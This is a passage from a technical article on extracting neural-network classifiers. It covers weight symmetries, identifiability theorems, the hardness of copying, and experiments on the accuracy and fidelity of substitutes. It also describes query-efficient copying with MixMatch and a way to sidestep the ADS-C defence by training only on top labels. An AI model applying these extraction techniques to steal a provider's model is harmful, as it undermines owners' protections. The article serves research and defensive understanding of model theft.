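The remaining mechanism is redundancy among a layer's outputs. Let *u* = ReLU(*x*) and *v* = ReLU(*x* + 1). When *x* is positive, *v* = *u* + 1. If a second-layer unit is on only for positive *x*, its output doesn't determine how much of it came from *u* and how much from *v*. For example, ReLU(*u* + *v* − 5) and ReLU(2*v* − 6) both equal ReLU(2*x* − 4) for every *x*.

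An attacker can still make a functionally equivalent copy, since any member of the class will do. But hidden symmetries weaken the case for inspecting a copy's internal values, because they let the copy differ from the victim in much more than the order and scale of its hidden units. In an extreme case that Stock and Gribonval point out, all of a unit's outgoing weights are zero, so its incoming weights can be anything. A victim could have a unit that tracks people's identities but has no effect on the output, and an equivalent copy might have no similar unit.

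The number of networks that compute the same function also depends on which inputs are allowed. ReLU(*x* − 2) is an ordinary unit if *x* can be any number, but it is dead (always outputs 0) if *x* is the brightness of a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. A copy that only has to match the victim on valid images therefore has more possible weight settings than one that has to match it everywhere.

### When permutation and scaling are the only symmetries

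Researchers call a weight setting identifiable if the function determines it up to permutation and scaling. Most of the proofs rely on the geometry of the function's kinks, the places where its slope changes abruptly. In a network with two inputs, each first-layer unit switches on or off along a straight line in the input plane. A second-layer unit switches along a line that bends where it crosses a first-layer line, because one of the unit's inputs changes slope there. The bends show which layer each line belongs to, and the sharpness of a bend depends on the weight between the two units.

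Rolnick and Körding turned this into a theorem about fully connected ReLU networks, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. It applies at any depth or width, under two geometric conditions. Neighbouring regions must compute different linear functions, so that every line leaves a visible kink, and the lines of any two connected units must cross somewhere. For almost all networks that meet these conditions, the kinks determine the architecture and all the hidden layers' weights, up to permutation and scaling. The formula with *w* fails the crossing condition because its two units switch at different values of *x*. The theorem is useful for checking a particular network, but it doesn't show how many networks meet the conditions.

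Later theorems address which architectures have any identifiable weight settings at all. In *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, Phuong and Lampert (2020) considered single-output networks of any depth in which every hidden layer has at least two units and is no wider than the layer before it. For each such architecture, they constructed a network whose only equivalents among "general" networks are its permuted and rescaled versions. Almost all networks are general; the definition excludes degenerate cases, such as units that exactly cancel each other out.

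In their abstract, Phuong and Lampert describe the result more broadly, saying that permutation and scaling are the only transformations of the weights that preserve the function. This claim concerns rules that work for every network with a given architecture, whereas a dead unit creates symmetries only in the networks that have one. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) proved a precise version of the claim about universal rules in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*. They showed that the only quasianalytic maps that preserve the function of every network are combinations of permutation and positive scaling. Quasianalytic maps are so smooth that their behaviour in one small region fixes their behaviour everywhere. The result extends to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, and to residual networks, which have connections that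 skip layers. But an attacker faces one particular victim, and its class can be much larger than the universal rules suggest.

Grigsby and colleagues studied networks of any depth in which no layer is narrower than the input. They proved that a set of weight settings with positive measure has no hidden symmetries, so random weights have some chance of landing in it. Their proof left out many architectures, including some with a hidden layer narrower than the input after a wider one. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) covers most of the missing architectures. Its theorem requires only that the input and every hidden layer be at least two units wide. Every such architecture has an open set of identifiable weight settings, meaning that each one stays identifiable after a small enough change to its weights. The paper also compares these networks with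 all others of the same architecture, not just with general ones.

The "most" in the title refers to architectures, not weight settings. An open set can be tiny, and the theorem doesn't quantify its size. Grillo and Montúfar also found open sets of networks that have extra symmetries even though no smaller version of the architecture could compute the same function. Removing wasted units is therefore not enough to make the weights identifiable.

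For a narrower group of networks, Gegenfurtner and colleagues described the complete equivalence class, including hidden symmetries, for almost all weight settings. These networks have two hidden layers (three layers counting the output) and restricted widths, which they call a bottleneck architecture. They also constructed deeper networks in which each pair of consecutive layers is identifiable on its own but the whole network isn't, so checking a network layer by layer can miss symmetries.

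| Theorem | Depth | Widths | Weight settings covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolnick and Körding | Any | Any | Almost all that meet two geometric conditions |
| Phuong and Lampert | Any | Never increasing before the output; hidden layers at least 2; one output | Some, compared only with general networks |
| Grigsby and colleagues | Any | No layer narrower than the input | Some, with positive measure |
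| Grillo and Montúfar | Any | Input and hidden layers at least 2 | Some, forming an open set |
| Gegenfurtner and colleagues | Two hidden layers | Bottleneck architectures | Almost all, but with extra symmetries in some cases |

An experiment by Grigsby and colleagues gives a rough idea of how common hidden symmetries are. They measured the functional dimension, the number of independent ways in which small changes to the weights can change the function. Scaling gives each hidden unit one direction that leaves the function unchanged, so the maximum is the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units. For a network with 1,000 weights and biases and 100 hidden units, the maximum is 900, and a lower figure points to hidden symmetries. *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) had already shown that the functional dimension varies within an architecture,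 so Grigsby and colleagues drew 5,000 random weight settings for each architecture.

| Width of input and hidden layers | Share at the maximum, three hidden layers | Share at the maximum, five hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

Hidden symmetries thus seem to be normal in deep, narrow networks. Widening the network raised the share of networks at the maximum when the input grew too, but with the input fixed at 5, wider hidden layers slightly lowered it. The true shares may be a little higher, because the method samples a limited number of inputs and can miss some directions. But it covers only small changes to the weights, so a network at the maximum could still have an equivalent with very different weights. All these networks were untrained, and training might make hidden symmetries more or less common.

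### Other activations and transformers

The symmetries change with the function that the units apply, known as the activation. An older choice is tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Doubling its input doesn't double its output, so scaling fails. But tanh(−*z*) = −tanh(*z*), so

3·tanh(2*x* − 4) = −3·tanh(−2*x* + 4)

Flipping the signs of a tanh unit's bias and of all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged, which is not generally true for a ReLU. Phuong and Lampert cite a 1994 result by Fefferman and Markel that the function of a tanh network determines its architecture and weights, up to permutations of the units and these sign flips. The result has conditions, but where it applies, only finitely many settings of the weights compute the same function. A single hidden layer of three tanh units has 6 orders and 8 combinations of signs, giving 48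 equivalent settings, compared with infinitely many for three ReLUs.

Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, have many more symmetries. Their attention heads set how much each word fragment influences the others. For each fragment, a head computes two lists of numbers, a query and a key, and the influence depends only on the products of queries with keys. If the lists had one number each, a query of 6 and a key of 2 would give the same product as a query of 3 and a key of 4. With longer lists, one can multiply the queries by any invertible matrix and undo the effect in the keys. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), a survey, lists this symmetry and a similar one between a head's value and output weights. The order of the heads is also arbitrary.

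If the queries and keys have 64 numbers each, the matrix between them has 64 × 64 = 4,096 free entries per head. A layer with 12 such heads, and values of the same length, has 98,304 free entries once the value and output weights are included. By comparison, a layer of 64 ReLU units has only 64 free scaling factors. These symmetries hold for every weight setting. A similar matrix ambiguity affects the recovery of a language model's last layer, which a later section covers. The known symmetries may not be the only ones, and researchers have only recently begun to classify those of transformers.

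### What the oracle leaves undetermined

The discussion so far assumes that the attacker sees exact outputs. The equivalence class grows when the oracle reveals less. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and hard labels also stay the same when every logit is multiplied by the same positive factor. The number added can vary between inputs, as long as it is the same for every class, so adding the same vector to the last-layer weights of every class changes neither the probabilities nor the labels.

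Ito and colleagues mention the case where the added amount is an affine function (a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant). Many other changes also leave the hard labels the same.

| Oracle returns | Changes to the logits that the attacker can't detect |
|---|---|
| Logits | None |
| Probabilities | Adding the same function to every logit |
| Hard label | Adding the same function to every logit, multiplying them all by the same positive factor, or any other change that keeps the same class on top |

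The last of these can hide whole units. Suppose a two-class model has one input and answers "yes" when *x* + ReLU(*x* − 5) is positive. The label changes only at *x* = 0. The ReLU outputs zero until *x* = 5, where the answer is already "yes", so deleting it would change the scores but no labels. An attacker who sees logits would find a kink at *x* = 5, but one who sees only labels cannot tell that the unit exists. Hard-label attacks therefore look for inputs where a unit's kink meets the decision boundary.

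### Victims that are hard to copy or check

Identifiability concerns what an attacker could learn from the complete function, and gives little information about how many queries that would take. Jagielski and colleagues used networks that output zero almost everywhere to prove that the number can be extremely large.

The building block is a bump made of three ReLUs:

*T*(*x*) = ReLU(*x* − *a*) + ReLU(*x* − *b*) − 2·ReLU(*x* − (*a* + *b*)/2)

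It is zero up to *a*, rises with slope 1 to the midpoint, falls back to zero at *b* and stays there. Now take *k* input features, give each its own bump, scale every bump to a height of 1, add them up, subtract *k* − 1 and apply a final ReLU. The result can be positive only if all *k* features are inside their intervals at once, since a single zero brings the sum down to *k* − 1 or less. (The published proof divides each bump by *b* − *a*, which gives a height of only ½, and for *k* of 2 or more the network would then be zero everywhere. The correct factor is 2/(*b* − *a*), and the theorem holds with it.)

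If each of the *k* features can take *p* values, the bump could be in any of *p*^*k* places. For instance, a network with two features might output zero unless one pixel has a brightness of exactly 100 and another exactly 37. Pixels usually have 256 brightness levels, so there are 65,536 combinations, and a query that returns zero rules out only one. The attacker may have to try nearly all of them. The theorem covers networks of width 3*k*, so a network with 30 units can require 256¹⁰ (about 10²⁴) queries, even if the attacker sees logits.

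This rules out a guarantee of exact equivalence, but it doesn't prevent high fidelity. An attacker could send no queries and submit a copy that always outputs zero. With *k* = 4, that copy would be wrong on about one in 4.3 billion uniformly distributed inputs, so it would also satisfy the (ε, δ) version of functional equivalence from the previous section, with δ = 10⁻⁹.

Jagielski and colleagues also proved the hardness result mentioned in the previous section, that checking whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard even when both sets of weights are known. They showed that a fast equivalence test could be used to quickly solve subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given target.

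Take the numbers 3, 5, 9 and 14 and a target of 17. The network has four inputs, each 0 or 1, which say whether to include each number. With *s* = 3*x*₁ + 5*x*₂ + 9*x*₃ + 14*x*₄, it computes

ReLU(*s* − 16.5) + ReLU(*s* − 17.5) − 2·ReLU(*s* − 17)

This is the same kind of bump, centred on the target. It gives ½ when *s* is 17 and zero for every other whole number. The second network always outputs zero. The two networks differ here because 3 + 5 + 9 = 17. With a target of 18 they would be equivalent, since no selection adds up to 18. Even someone who can read all the weights has to solve the puzzle to decide whether the networks are equivalent. Trying every selection takes at most 16 checks with four numbers, but up to about 10³⁰ with 100.

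Subset sum is easy when the numbers are small, because a program can keep a list of the totals it has reached. The hard cases in this construction therefore need weights with more digits than ordinary networks store. Equivalence can still be hard to check when the weights are small. Jagielski and colleagues mention a similar proof technique based on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that networks can encode with small weights.

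The hardness also depends on restricting the inputs to 0 and 1. If they could be any numbers, setting *x*₁ to 17/3 and the rest to zero would show that the two networks differ. For almost all networks with one hidden layer and unrestricted inputs, one can test equivalence by converting both to canonical form, sorting the units and comparing the weights. Gegenfurtner and colleagues give a polynomial-time test for their bottleneck networks, whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. These tests don't contradict the NP-hardness result, which is about the worst case over all networks.

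Trained networks needn't resemble either construction. Training adjusts weights to fit examples, and a bump that no example touches doesn't affect the fit, so training is unlikely to produce one, though an owner could plant one deliberately. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that an efficient attack has to assume that such cases don't occur. Their attack on networks with one hidden layer makes this assumption and needs a number of queries roughly proportional to the number of weights.

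They also cite a result by Das and colleagues that doesn't depend on a specially built victim. It shows that, for deep networks with random weights, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with depth if the learning method uses only noisy averages over the data. They count gradient descent among these methods. This is a more serious warning for attackers who train substitutes, but trained networks don't have random weights, and the result doesn't apply to attacks that solve for the weights directly.

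The identifiability theorems leave a similar gap, since they may not cover a trained victim's weights. Rolnick and Körding tested their recovery algorithm on small trained and untrained networks. It sometimes failed to find a small fraction of the second layer's weights, which they attributed to pairs of units whose lines never cross or barely cross.

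## Experiments on substitutes: task accuracy against fidelity

In most experiments, substitutes learn the victim's correct answers much better than its mistakes, so high accuracy is easier to reach than high fidelity.

### What the victim's labels teach

Suppose a victim model labels 1,000 animal photographs and gets 940 right. The correct labels fit a pattern that any decent image classifier can learn, because photographs of cats have a lot in common. The 60 wrong labels may have little in common except that this victim got them wrong. A large enough substitute can memorise them, but that hardly helps it predict which new photographs the victim will mislabel, because on those it mostly follows the general pattern, which gives the right answer.

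This applies only to scattered mistakes. If the victim calls every white cat a rabbit, the substitute will learn that error too, because it is a consistent pattern. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, analyse an idealised version of this case. Their teacher lacks one of the factors that determine the true answer, and their student learns only from the teacher's outputs. As the missing factor becomes more important, the student's error against the truth grows while its error against the teacher stays exactly the same, so a student can copy its teacher very closely and still be bad at the task.

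The attacker's choice of inputs also affects accuracy and fidelity. A classifier usually makes few mistakes on its own training data, so an attacker who queries it with that data sees few mistakes to copy. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, tested distillation on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained teachers on half of the training images, then trained some students on the teachers' answers for that half and others on the answers for the other half, without showing either group the true labels. Students that learned from the teachers' own training images were more accurate on test images but agreed with the teachers less, which fits this explanation.

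### High accuracy from few queries

Jagielski and colleagues showed in 2019 that training a substitute could work against a large, modern image classifier. Their victim had 193 million weights and had been trained on a billion Instagram images. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, its five highest-scoring guesses included the correct class for 97.2% of images (its top-5 accuracy). The attacker had ImageNet's 1.3 million training images but not their labels, and queried the victim to label them.

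The larger of the two copies reached a top-5 accuracy of 94.26%. The same architecture trained on ImageNet's own labels reached 93.70%, so training on the victim's answers removed about 9% of the errors. Top-5 fidelity was 95.11% for the model trained on ImageNet's labels, which had never queried the victim, and 96.24% for the copy. More than a million queries therefore added only about one percentage point of agreement.

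The team also tried to train better copies with fewer queries by using semi-supervised learning, which trains a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. For ImageNet, they queried the victim on a tenth of the images. They also rotated images by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained the copy to predict the rotation, which needs no labels. This raised the larger copy's top-5 accuracy from 84.81% to 86.17% and its fidelity from 86.36% to 88.16%.

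MixMatch, a method that includes guessing labels for the unlabelled images and training on the guesses, made a much bigger difference on two smaller datasets, SVHN (photographs of house-number digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). Each cell below gives accuracy first, then fidelity.

| Dataset and victim's accuracy | Queries | Ordinary training | MixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 97.36% | 250 | 79.25% / 79.48% | 95.82% / 96.38% |
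| SVHN, 97.36% | 4,000 | 94.25% / 94.71% | 97.07% / 97.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 95.75% | 250 | 53.35% / 53.61% | 87.98% / 88.79% |
| CIFAR-10, 95.75% | 4,000 | 86.51% / 87.37% | 93.29% / 93.99% |

MixMatch with 250 queries beat ordinary training with 4,000. It also used the rest of the training images (73,257 for SVHN), which a real attacker may not have. These extra images contain no information about the victim, but they help the copy learn what digits look like. This raises fidelity because the victim nearly always classifies digits correctly.

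The two figures in each cell differ slightly because fidelity counts the victim's mistakes that the copy repeats, while accuracy counts those it corrects. Both measures also count the images that the victim and the copy both label correctly, so when fidelity is higher than accuracy, the copy repeats more mistakes than it corrects. For MixMatch on SVHN with 250 queries, the difference is 0.56% of test images.

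Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, compared published attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers. Among those using fewer than 2,500 queries, MixMatch still had the highest fidelity, at 91.39% with 1,000 queries. The paper's own attack reached 84.23% with the same number, though it used only labels, while MixMatch used probabilities.

### Repeating the same extraction

Jagielski and colleagues repeated one attack many times on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, to find out how much of a copy's disagreement with the victim comes from chance. Training a neural network is random in at least two ways. The weights start at random values, and the training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), goes through the examples in random order. A number called a seed fixes each of these, so two runs with the same seeds start from the same weights and process the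 examples in the same order.

The attacker in this experiment was about as strong as possible, with the victim's training images and full knowledge of its training procedure. In one setting the attacker also used the victim's two seeds. In the others the attacker changed the starting weights, the order of examples or both. The experiment ran each setting ten times and measured fidelity on three kinds of input: ordinary test images, adversarial examples made on the victim, and images of uniform random noise.

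| Inputs | Both seeds the same | Same order only | Same starting weights only | Both different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.7% | 93.2% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial examples | 73.6% | 65.4% | 65.3% | 67.1% |
| Uniform noise | 65.7% | 60.2% | 59.0% | 60.2% |

The seeds made almost no difference on test images. They mattered more on the other inputs, but sharing only one seed was no better than sharing neither. Jagielski and colleagues attribute the disagreement that remained with both seeds fixed to the graphics processor, which doesn't always add numbers in the same order and so rounds them differently. A difference in training targets may also have contributed. If the victim learned from the dataset's labels, as is usual, the copies were trained to produce different outputs, because they learned from the victim's answers.

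All three rows describe the same copies. Training had constrained their outputs on pictures of clothing, and they agreed much less on inputs unlike anything in the data. Agreement also varied among the test images, and the disagreements were mostly about odd-looking items. The team ranked the images by how typical they were of their class. By two of its typicality measures, nearly all of the 90 trained models agreed with the victim on roughly the most typical half.

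The experiment shows that knowing the victim's training data and training procedure isn't enough to get an exact copy by ordinary training. The paper also concludes that even an attacker with the exact training set can't get past a fidelity of about 93.4%. That is too strong as a general statement, even about Fashion-MNIST, because the paper later reports preliminary runs on that dataset with fidelities of 95% and 96.5%.

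### A theorem about random networks

In *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (2019), Das, Gollapudi and colleagues proved the theorem that Jagielski and colleagues cite. It applies to statistical-query learners, which roughly include gradient descent. Such a learner chooses a function of an input and its label and receives the function's average value over all inputs, within a small error, without seeing individual examples.

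The units of the victim network output only the sign of their weighted sum, +1 or −1. The proof follows two different inputs through the layers. Let *c* be the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. After one more layer, the expected cosine is

(2/π) · arcsin(*c*)

If one ignores random variation around the expected values, the cosine between two similar inputs falls from 0.9 to about 0.71 after one layer, then to 0.51, 0.34, 0.22 and 0.14. Each later layer multiplies it by roughly 0.64. A deep network of this kind therefore gives nearly unrelated outputs for similar inputs, and averages over inputs then contain almost no information about which random network produced them. A learner whose number of queries grows only polynomially with depth can beat coin-flipping by at most an amount that shrinks exponentially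 with depth.

Das and colleagues could only conjecture the same result for ReLU networks. *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks* (2020) later extended the theorem to a wider class of activations. In experiments, Das and colleagues trained students on 10 million examples labelled by random teacher networks with sign, ReLU or S-shaped sigmoid units. The students were as wide as the teacher and had at least as many layers. For all three types of unit, they were near-perfect when the teacher was shallow but did no better than guessing when it was deep. Making the students wider didn't noticeably help.

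This has limited bearing on the randomness experiment. The theorem describes victims that a learner can't copy at all, with agreement near 50% on a two-class problem. Copies of the trained Fashion-MNIST victim agreed with it on 93% of test images, so we only need to explain why they disagreed on the other 7%.

### Which mistakes a copy repeats

Fidelity counts both the correct answers a copy shares with its victim and the mistakes it repeats. To separate the two, Oliynyk and colleagues measured joint accuracy, the share of inputs that both models get right (*r* in the formulas for comparing accuracy and fidelity). They attacked three victims trained on CIFAR-10 that returned only labels. One was a SimpleNet, a fairly small network. The other two were ResNet-34s, about four times as large, one trained from scratch and the other pretrained on ImageNet.

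The most striking result comes from the ResNet-34 trained from scratch. The victim was 93.61% accurate. After 45,000 queries with images from the original dataset, a copy with the same architecture was 96.67% accurate but had a fidelity of only 93.50%. Joint accuracy was 92.15%, so the copy reproduced

92.15 / 93.61 = 98.44%

of the victim's correct answers. The rest of its fidelity came from shared mistakes. These made up 93.50 − 92.15 = 1.35% of the test images, while the victim was wrong on 100 − 93.61 = 6.39% of them. The copy therefore reproduced

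1.35 / 6.39 = 21.13%

of the victim's errors. In terms of the 10,000 test images, the victim got 639 wrong. The copy repeated 135 of these errors, corrected 452 and gave a different wrong answer on the other 52. It also got 146 images wrong that the victim had got right.

The same calculation for all three victims, each copied with its own architecture, gives:

| Victim | Correct answers reproduced | Errors repeated | Errors corrected | Different wrong answer |
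|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 94.8% | 43.6% | 39.4% | 17.0% |
| ResNet-34 from scratch | 98.4% | 21.1% | 70.7% | 8.1% |
| ResNet-34 pretrained | 98.2% | 51.4% | 39.2% | 9.4% |

The 21% figure is the exception, probably because of pretraining. All the ResNet copies started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, including the copy of the victim trained from scratch. That copy had the benefit of pretraining that its victim lacked, which would explain how it outperformed the victim by three percentage points. In the other two rows, the victim and copy had the same kind of starting weights, and the copy repeated about half of the victim's errors. Oliynyk and colleagues suggest this explanation, but only as speculation.

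As queries increased from 1,000 to 45,000, the pretrained copy reproduced more of the correct answers given by the victim trained from scratch (98%, up from 82%) but fewer of its errors (21%, down from 32%). The extra data made the copy better at classifying photographs, and its fidelity rose only because the victim was usually right.

A ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-34, repeated 30% of the same victim's errors when it learned from CIFAR-10 images, and 43% when it learned from CINIC-10, a harder dataset with the same kinds of pictures. Overall fidelity, however, fell from 93.40% to 89.64%. Stanton and colleagues got a similar result by splitting the training data. Part of the increase in repeated errors may be due to chance, because the CINIC-10 copy made more than twice as many mistakes in total.

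None of these percentages shows how many errors a copy learned from the victim, since separately trained classifiers often fail on the same pictures. Comparing copies of different victims can help separate copied errors from those that classifiers tend to share. Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026), in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, trained five kinds of student on each of six teachers. The task was to recognise which sprays of particles at the Large Hadron Collider came from top quarks. The students repeated even mistakes that only their own teacher made. Shared difficulty can't explain those, so the students did copy some errors. The weakest teacher's students still outperformed it, but unlike most attackers' substitutes, they also learned from the true labels.

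### Does the victim's accuracy limit fidelity?

Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that a victim's accuracy limits the fidelity of its copy. In all their runs where the victim and copy had the same architecture and learned from the original data, the copy's fidelity stayed below the victim's accuracy. Their explanation is that mistakes are harder to copy than correct answers, so a victim that makes fewer mistakes is easier to copy.

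The explanation is reasonable, but victim accuracy isn't an upper bound. A copy that is exactly as accurate as the victim could in principle agree with it everywhere, and many experiments have produced fidelities above the victim's accuracy:

| Experiment | Victim's accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 copy of SimpleNet, CIFAR-10 (Oliynyk and colleagues) | 91.76% | 91.95% |
| MixMatch with 4,000 queries, SVHN (Jagielski and colleagues) | 97.36% | 97.61% |
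| Randomness experiment, Fashion-MNIST (Jagielski and colleagues) | about 90% | 93.1–93.7% |
| ResNet-20 copied into a ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 (Stanton and colleagues) | 70.5% | 77% |
| LeNet-5 copied into a LeNet-5, handwritten digits (Stanton and colleagues) | 84–86% | over 99% |

The first row and the claim come from the same paper. That paper's comparison of published attacks also includes one by Pape and colleagues that reached 94.09% fidelity to a victim model with 93.70% accuracy.

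Fidelity exceeds the victim's accuracy when the copy repeats more of the victim's errors than it misses of the victim's correct answers. The copy of the ResNet-34 trained from scratch fell just short, repeating 135 errors and missing 146 correct answers. The LeNet-5, a small, early image-recognition network, met this condition easily. Stanton and colleagues trained the teacher on only 200 images of digits, so that it made many mistakes, and then trained the student on the teacher's answers to hundreds of thousands of other images. Because the network was simple and had so many examples of the teacher's errors, the student learned nearly all of them.

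There is still a tendency in the direction that Oliynyk and colleagues describe. If a copy reproduces a share *c* of the correct answers of a victim with accuracy *a*, and a share *e* of its errors, then

fidelity = *a*·*c* + (1 − *a*)·*e*

If *c* and *e* stay the same, a more accurate victim is easier to copy. With *c* = 98% and *e* = 40%, raising the victim's accuracy from 90% to 95% raises fidelity from 92.2% to 95.1%. But *c* and *e* may change with the victim. SimpleNet copies trained from scratch had a fidelity of 91.41% to a ResNet-34 trained from scratch and 90.33% to a pretrained one, although the pretrained victim was more accurate. The gap was larger when the attacker used images from an image generator, with a fidelity of 68% to the victim trained from scratch and 51% to the pretrained one.

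### Students that don't match their teachers

Like attackers, distillation researchers have trouble making a student model match its teacher, but they have the teacher's weights, so they can do experiments that attackers can't. Stanton and colleagues used this access to find out why the mismatch occurs.

"Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?" first distilled a ResNet-56 into another ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, so the student could have represented the teacher's function exactly. Its agreement with the teacher on test images still stayed below 80%. Adding artificial training images raised agreement but lowered the student's accuracy. With few images, the student had been more accurate than the teacher, which required it to disagree with the teacher on some inputs, and closer imitation removed that advantage. When the teacher was a more accurate ensemble of three networks, extra images raised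 both agreement and accuracy.

With a teacher made of five networks, the best of many training recipes reached 86% agreement. Even this figure overstates how much the student learned from that particular teacher. As a control, the team trained other students in the same way on a different, independently trained teacher. These students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as its own students did. An attacker can rarely run this control, because it requires a second victim of the same kind, but it would be useful in extraction experiments.

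The team tested several explanations. A student with more capacity did hardly any better. Other architectures, the larger ImageNet dataset and a text-classification task gave similar results. More varied training images helped only a little. That left the optimisation itself, because students often didn't match their teachers even on the examples they had trained on. Agreement on those examples was 95% with 50,000 artificial images added and 60% with the heaviest image alterations.

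In a smaller experiment, a ResNet-20 student agreed with its ResNet-20 teacher on 79% of training examples after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. The team then started students at points between random weights and the teacher's final weights. Students that started a quarter of the way or less towards the teacher ended up with poor agreement, while those that started 37.5% of the way reached nearly 100%. So a perfect solution existed, but gradient descent found it only when it started nearby.

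Starting students from the teacher's own initial weights didn't increase agreement. Over ten trials, these students agreed with their teachers on 77.10% of test images, compared with 77.17% for students with random starts. Sharing the starting weights also made no difference on test images in the randomness experiment on Fashion-MNIST. The two teams emphasise different causes, chance and optimisation, but the explanations are compatible. If training can end at many solutions that fit the data about equally well, chance determines which one a particular run reaches.

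Later work has asked whether the mismatch is a bad thing. *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (2023) argues that certain systematic deviations from the teacher can be desirable, because they may help explain how a student outperforms it. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) examined language models, measuring fidelity by the similarity of teacher and student responses. Distillation made students more similar to their teachers than ordinary fine-tuning did, but the correlation between similarity and performance was weak and not statistically significant. These results suggest that a copy can work well without closely matching its teacher, and that its performance is a poor guide to its fidelity.

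### What raises fidelity

Attackers usually get a better substitute by training on the victim's probabilities than on its labels alone. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 44 papers on copying image classifiers, and every paper that compared the two found this. The size of the benefit depends on how confident the victim is. In *ADS-C*, Ullah and Khojasteh (2026) trained substitutes on a CIFAR-10 victim that typically gave its top class a probability above 99.999%. Its probabilities were nearly the same as hard labels, and substitutes trained on them were 81.44% accurate, compared with 81.55% for those trained on labels alone.

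Softening the probabilities can bring out the remaining information. In experiments by Stanton and colleagues, using a temperature of 4 increased agreement more than most changes to the training images did. This works for an attacker only if the service returns enough decimal places. If the service rounds to four decimal places, the CIFAR-10 victim typically returns 1 for one class and 0 for the other nine, which leaves no further information for softening to bring out.

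Another method is to match the victim's slopes as well as its outputs. The gradient of a model's output says how it changes when each pixel changes slightly, and gradient matching adds a penalty for differences between the two models' gradients:

loss = sum over inputs *x* of [ *H*(*f*(*x*), *g*(*x*)) + α·|∇*f*(*x*) − ∇*g*(*x*)|² ]

*H* is the cross-entropy between the victim's probabilities and the copy's, ∇ is the gradient, and α sets the weight of the second term. This term discourages the copy from matching the victim at a point but diverging quickly around it. In the preliminary runs on Fashion-MNIST, Jagielski and colleagues found that the penalty raised fidelity from 95% to 96.5%, removing almost a third of the disagreements. But it assumes that the service returns gradients, which is more access than their own attacks needed, and they didn't test it on larger datasets.

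A substitute doesn't need the victim's architecture to reach high overall fidelity. Oliynyk and colleagues copied a SimpleNet with 90.61% fidelity using another SimpleNet, and with 91.95% using a pretrained ResNet-34. With only 1,000 queries, a ResNet-18 copied a ResNet-34 victim trained from scratch more faithfully (82.50%) than another ResNet-34 did (78.74%). They recommend choosing an architecture that suits the attacker's data rather than trying to match the victim's.

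That advice is sound for an attacker who wants accuracy or a high overall score, but it may be wrong for one who wants to reproduce the victim's mistakes. The SimpleNet copy repeated 43.6% of SimpleNet's errors, while the ResNet-34 copy repeated only 19.4%. The larger model scored higher because it matched more of the correct answers, which far outnumber the errors. The two copies also differ in pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show whether architecture or training was responsible. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend matching the victim's training strategy, using pretrained weights if the victim did and training from scratch if it didn't. The SimpleNet copies support this, since they had higher fidelity to victims trained from scratch.

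### A defence that lowers accuracy and agreement together

The owner of a victim model can distort its probabilities if they help the attacker. Ullah and Khojasteh designed a defence for classifiers, ADS-C, that does this without changing the top label. The owner keeps a small hidden model as a stand-in for the attacker's student and uses it to estimate how much raising each class's score on a given query would harm a student in training. The service then adds a multiple of these estimates to the victim's scores. For each query, it uses the largest multiple, up to a chosen maximum, that keeps the original top class ahead by a small margin.

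The earlier cat picture has logits of 3 for cat, 2 for fox, 1 for dog and −1 for horse. If the harm estimates are 0, 1, 4 and 6, adding them in full would raise dog and horse to 5, ahead of cat. The largest multiple that keeps cat ahead by the required margin of 0.05 is about 0.49. The service then returns cat 34.6%, dog 32.9%, fox 20.7% and horse 11.8%. The label is still right, but a student trained on these probabilities will learn that the picture is almost as likely to show a dog as a cat.

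At the strongest setting they tested, students did much worse:

| Dataset | Victim's accuracy, before and after | Student's accuracy | Agreement with the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.70% | 81.44% → 51.80% | 83% → 52% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.23% | 47.34% → 29.95% | 49% → 31% |

Agreement fell along with accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a student that is 51.80% accurate can agree with a victim that is 92.70% accurate on at most 59.1% of inputs, so the student's lower accuracy accounts for at least 24 of the 31 percentage points it lost in agreement. The defence makes a copy less faithful mainly by making it worse at the task. It does not affect users who read only the label, but it distorts the probabilities that other users rely on, for example to judge risk.

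An attacker can avoid the damage by discarding the distorted probabilities and training the student only on the top labels. The defence never changes the top label, so the student learns exactly what it would have learned without the defence. Such students reached 81.55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.01% on CIFAR-100, practically the same as students trained on the undistorted probabilities.

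## Demonstrations of direct weight recovery

Trained substitutes usually fail to reproduce many of the victim's mistakes, even when the attacker has every advantage. An attacker who solves for the weights can get a copy that reproduces nearly all of those mistakes, and researchers have done this with trained networks since 2019. However, the networks are small, and most of the attacks need much more from the oracle than an ordinary service provides.

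### A network with two hidden units

Suppose the victim has two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

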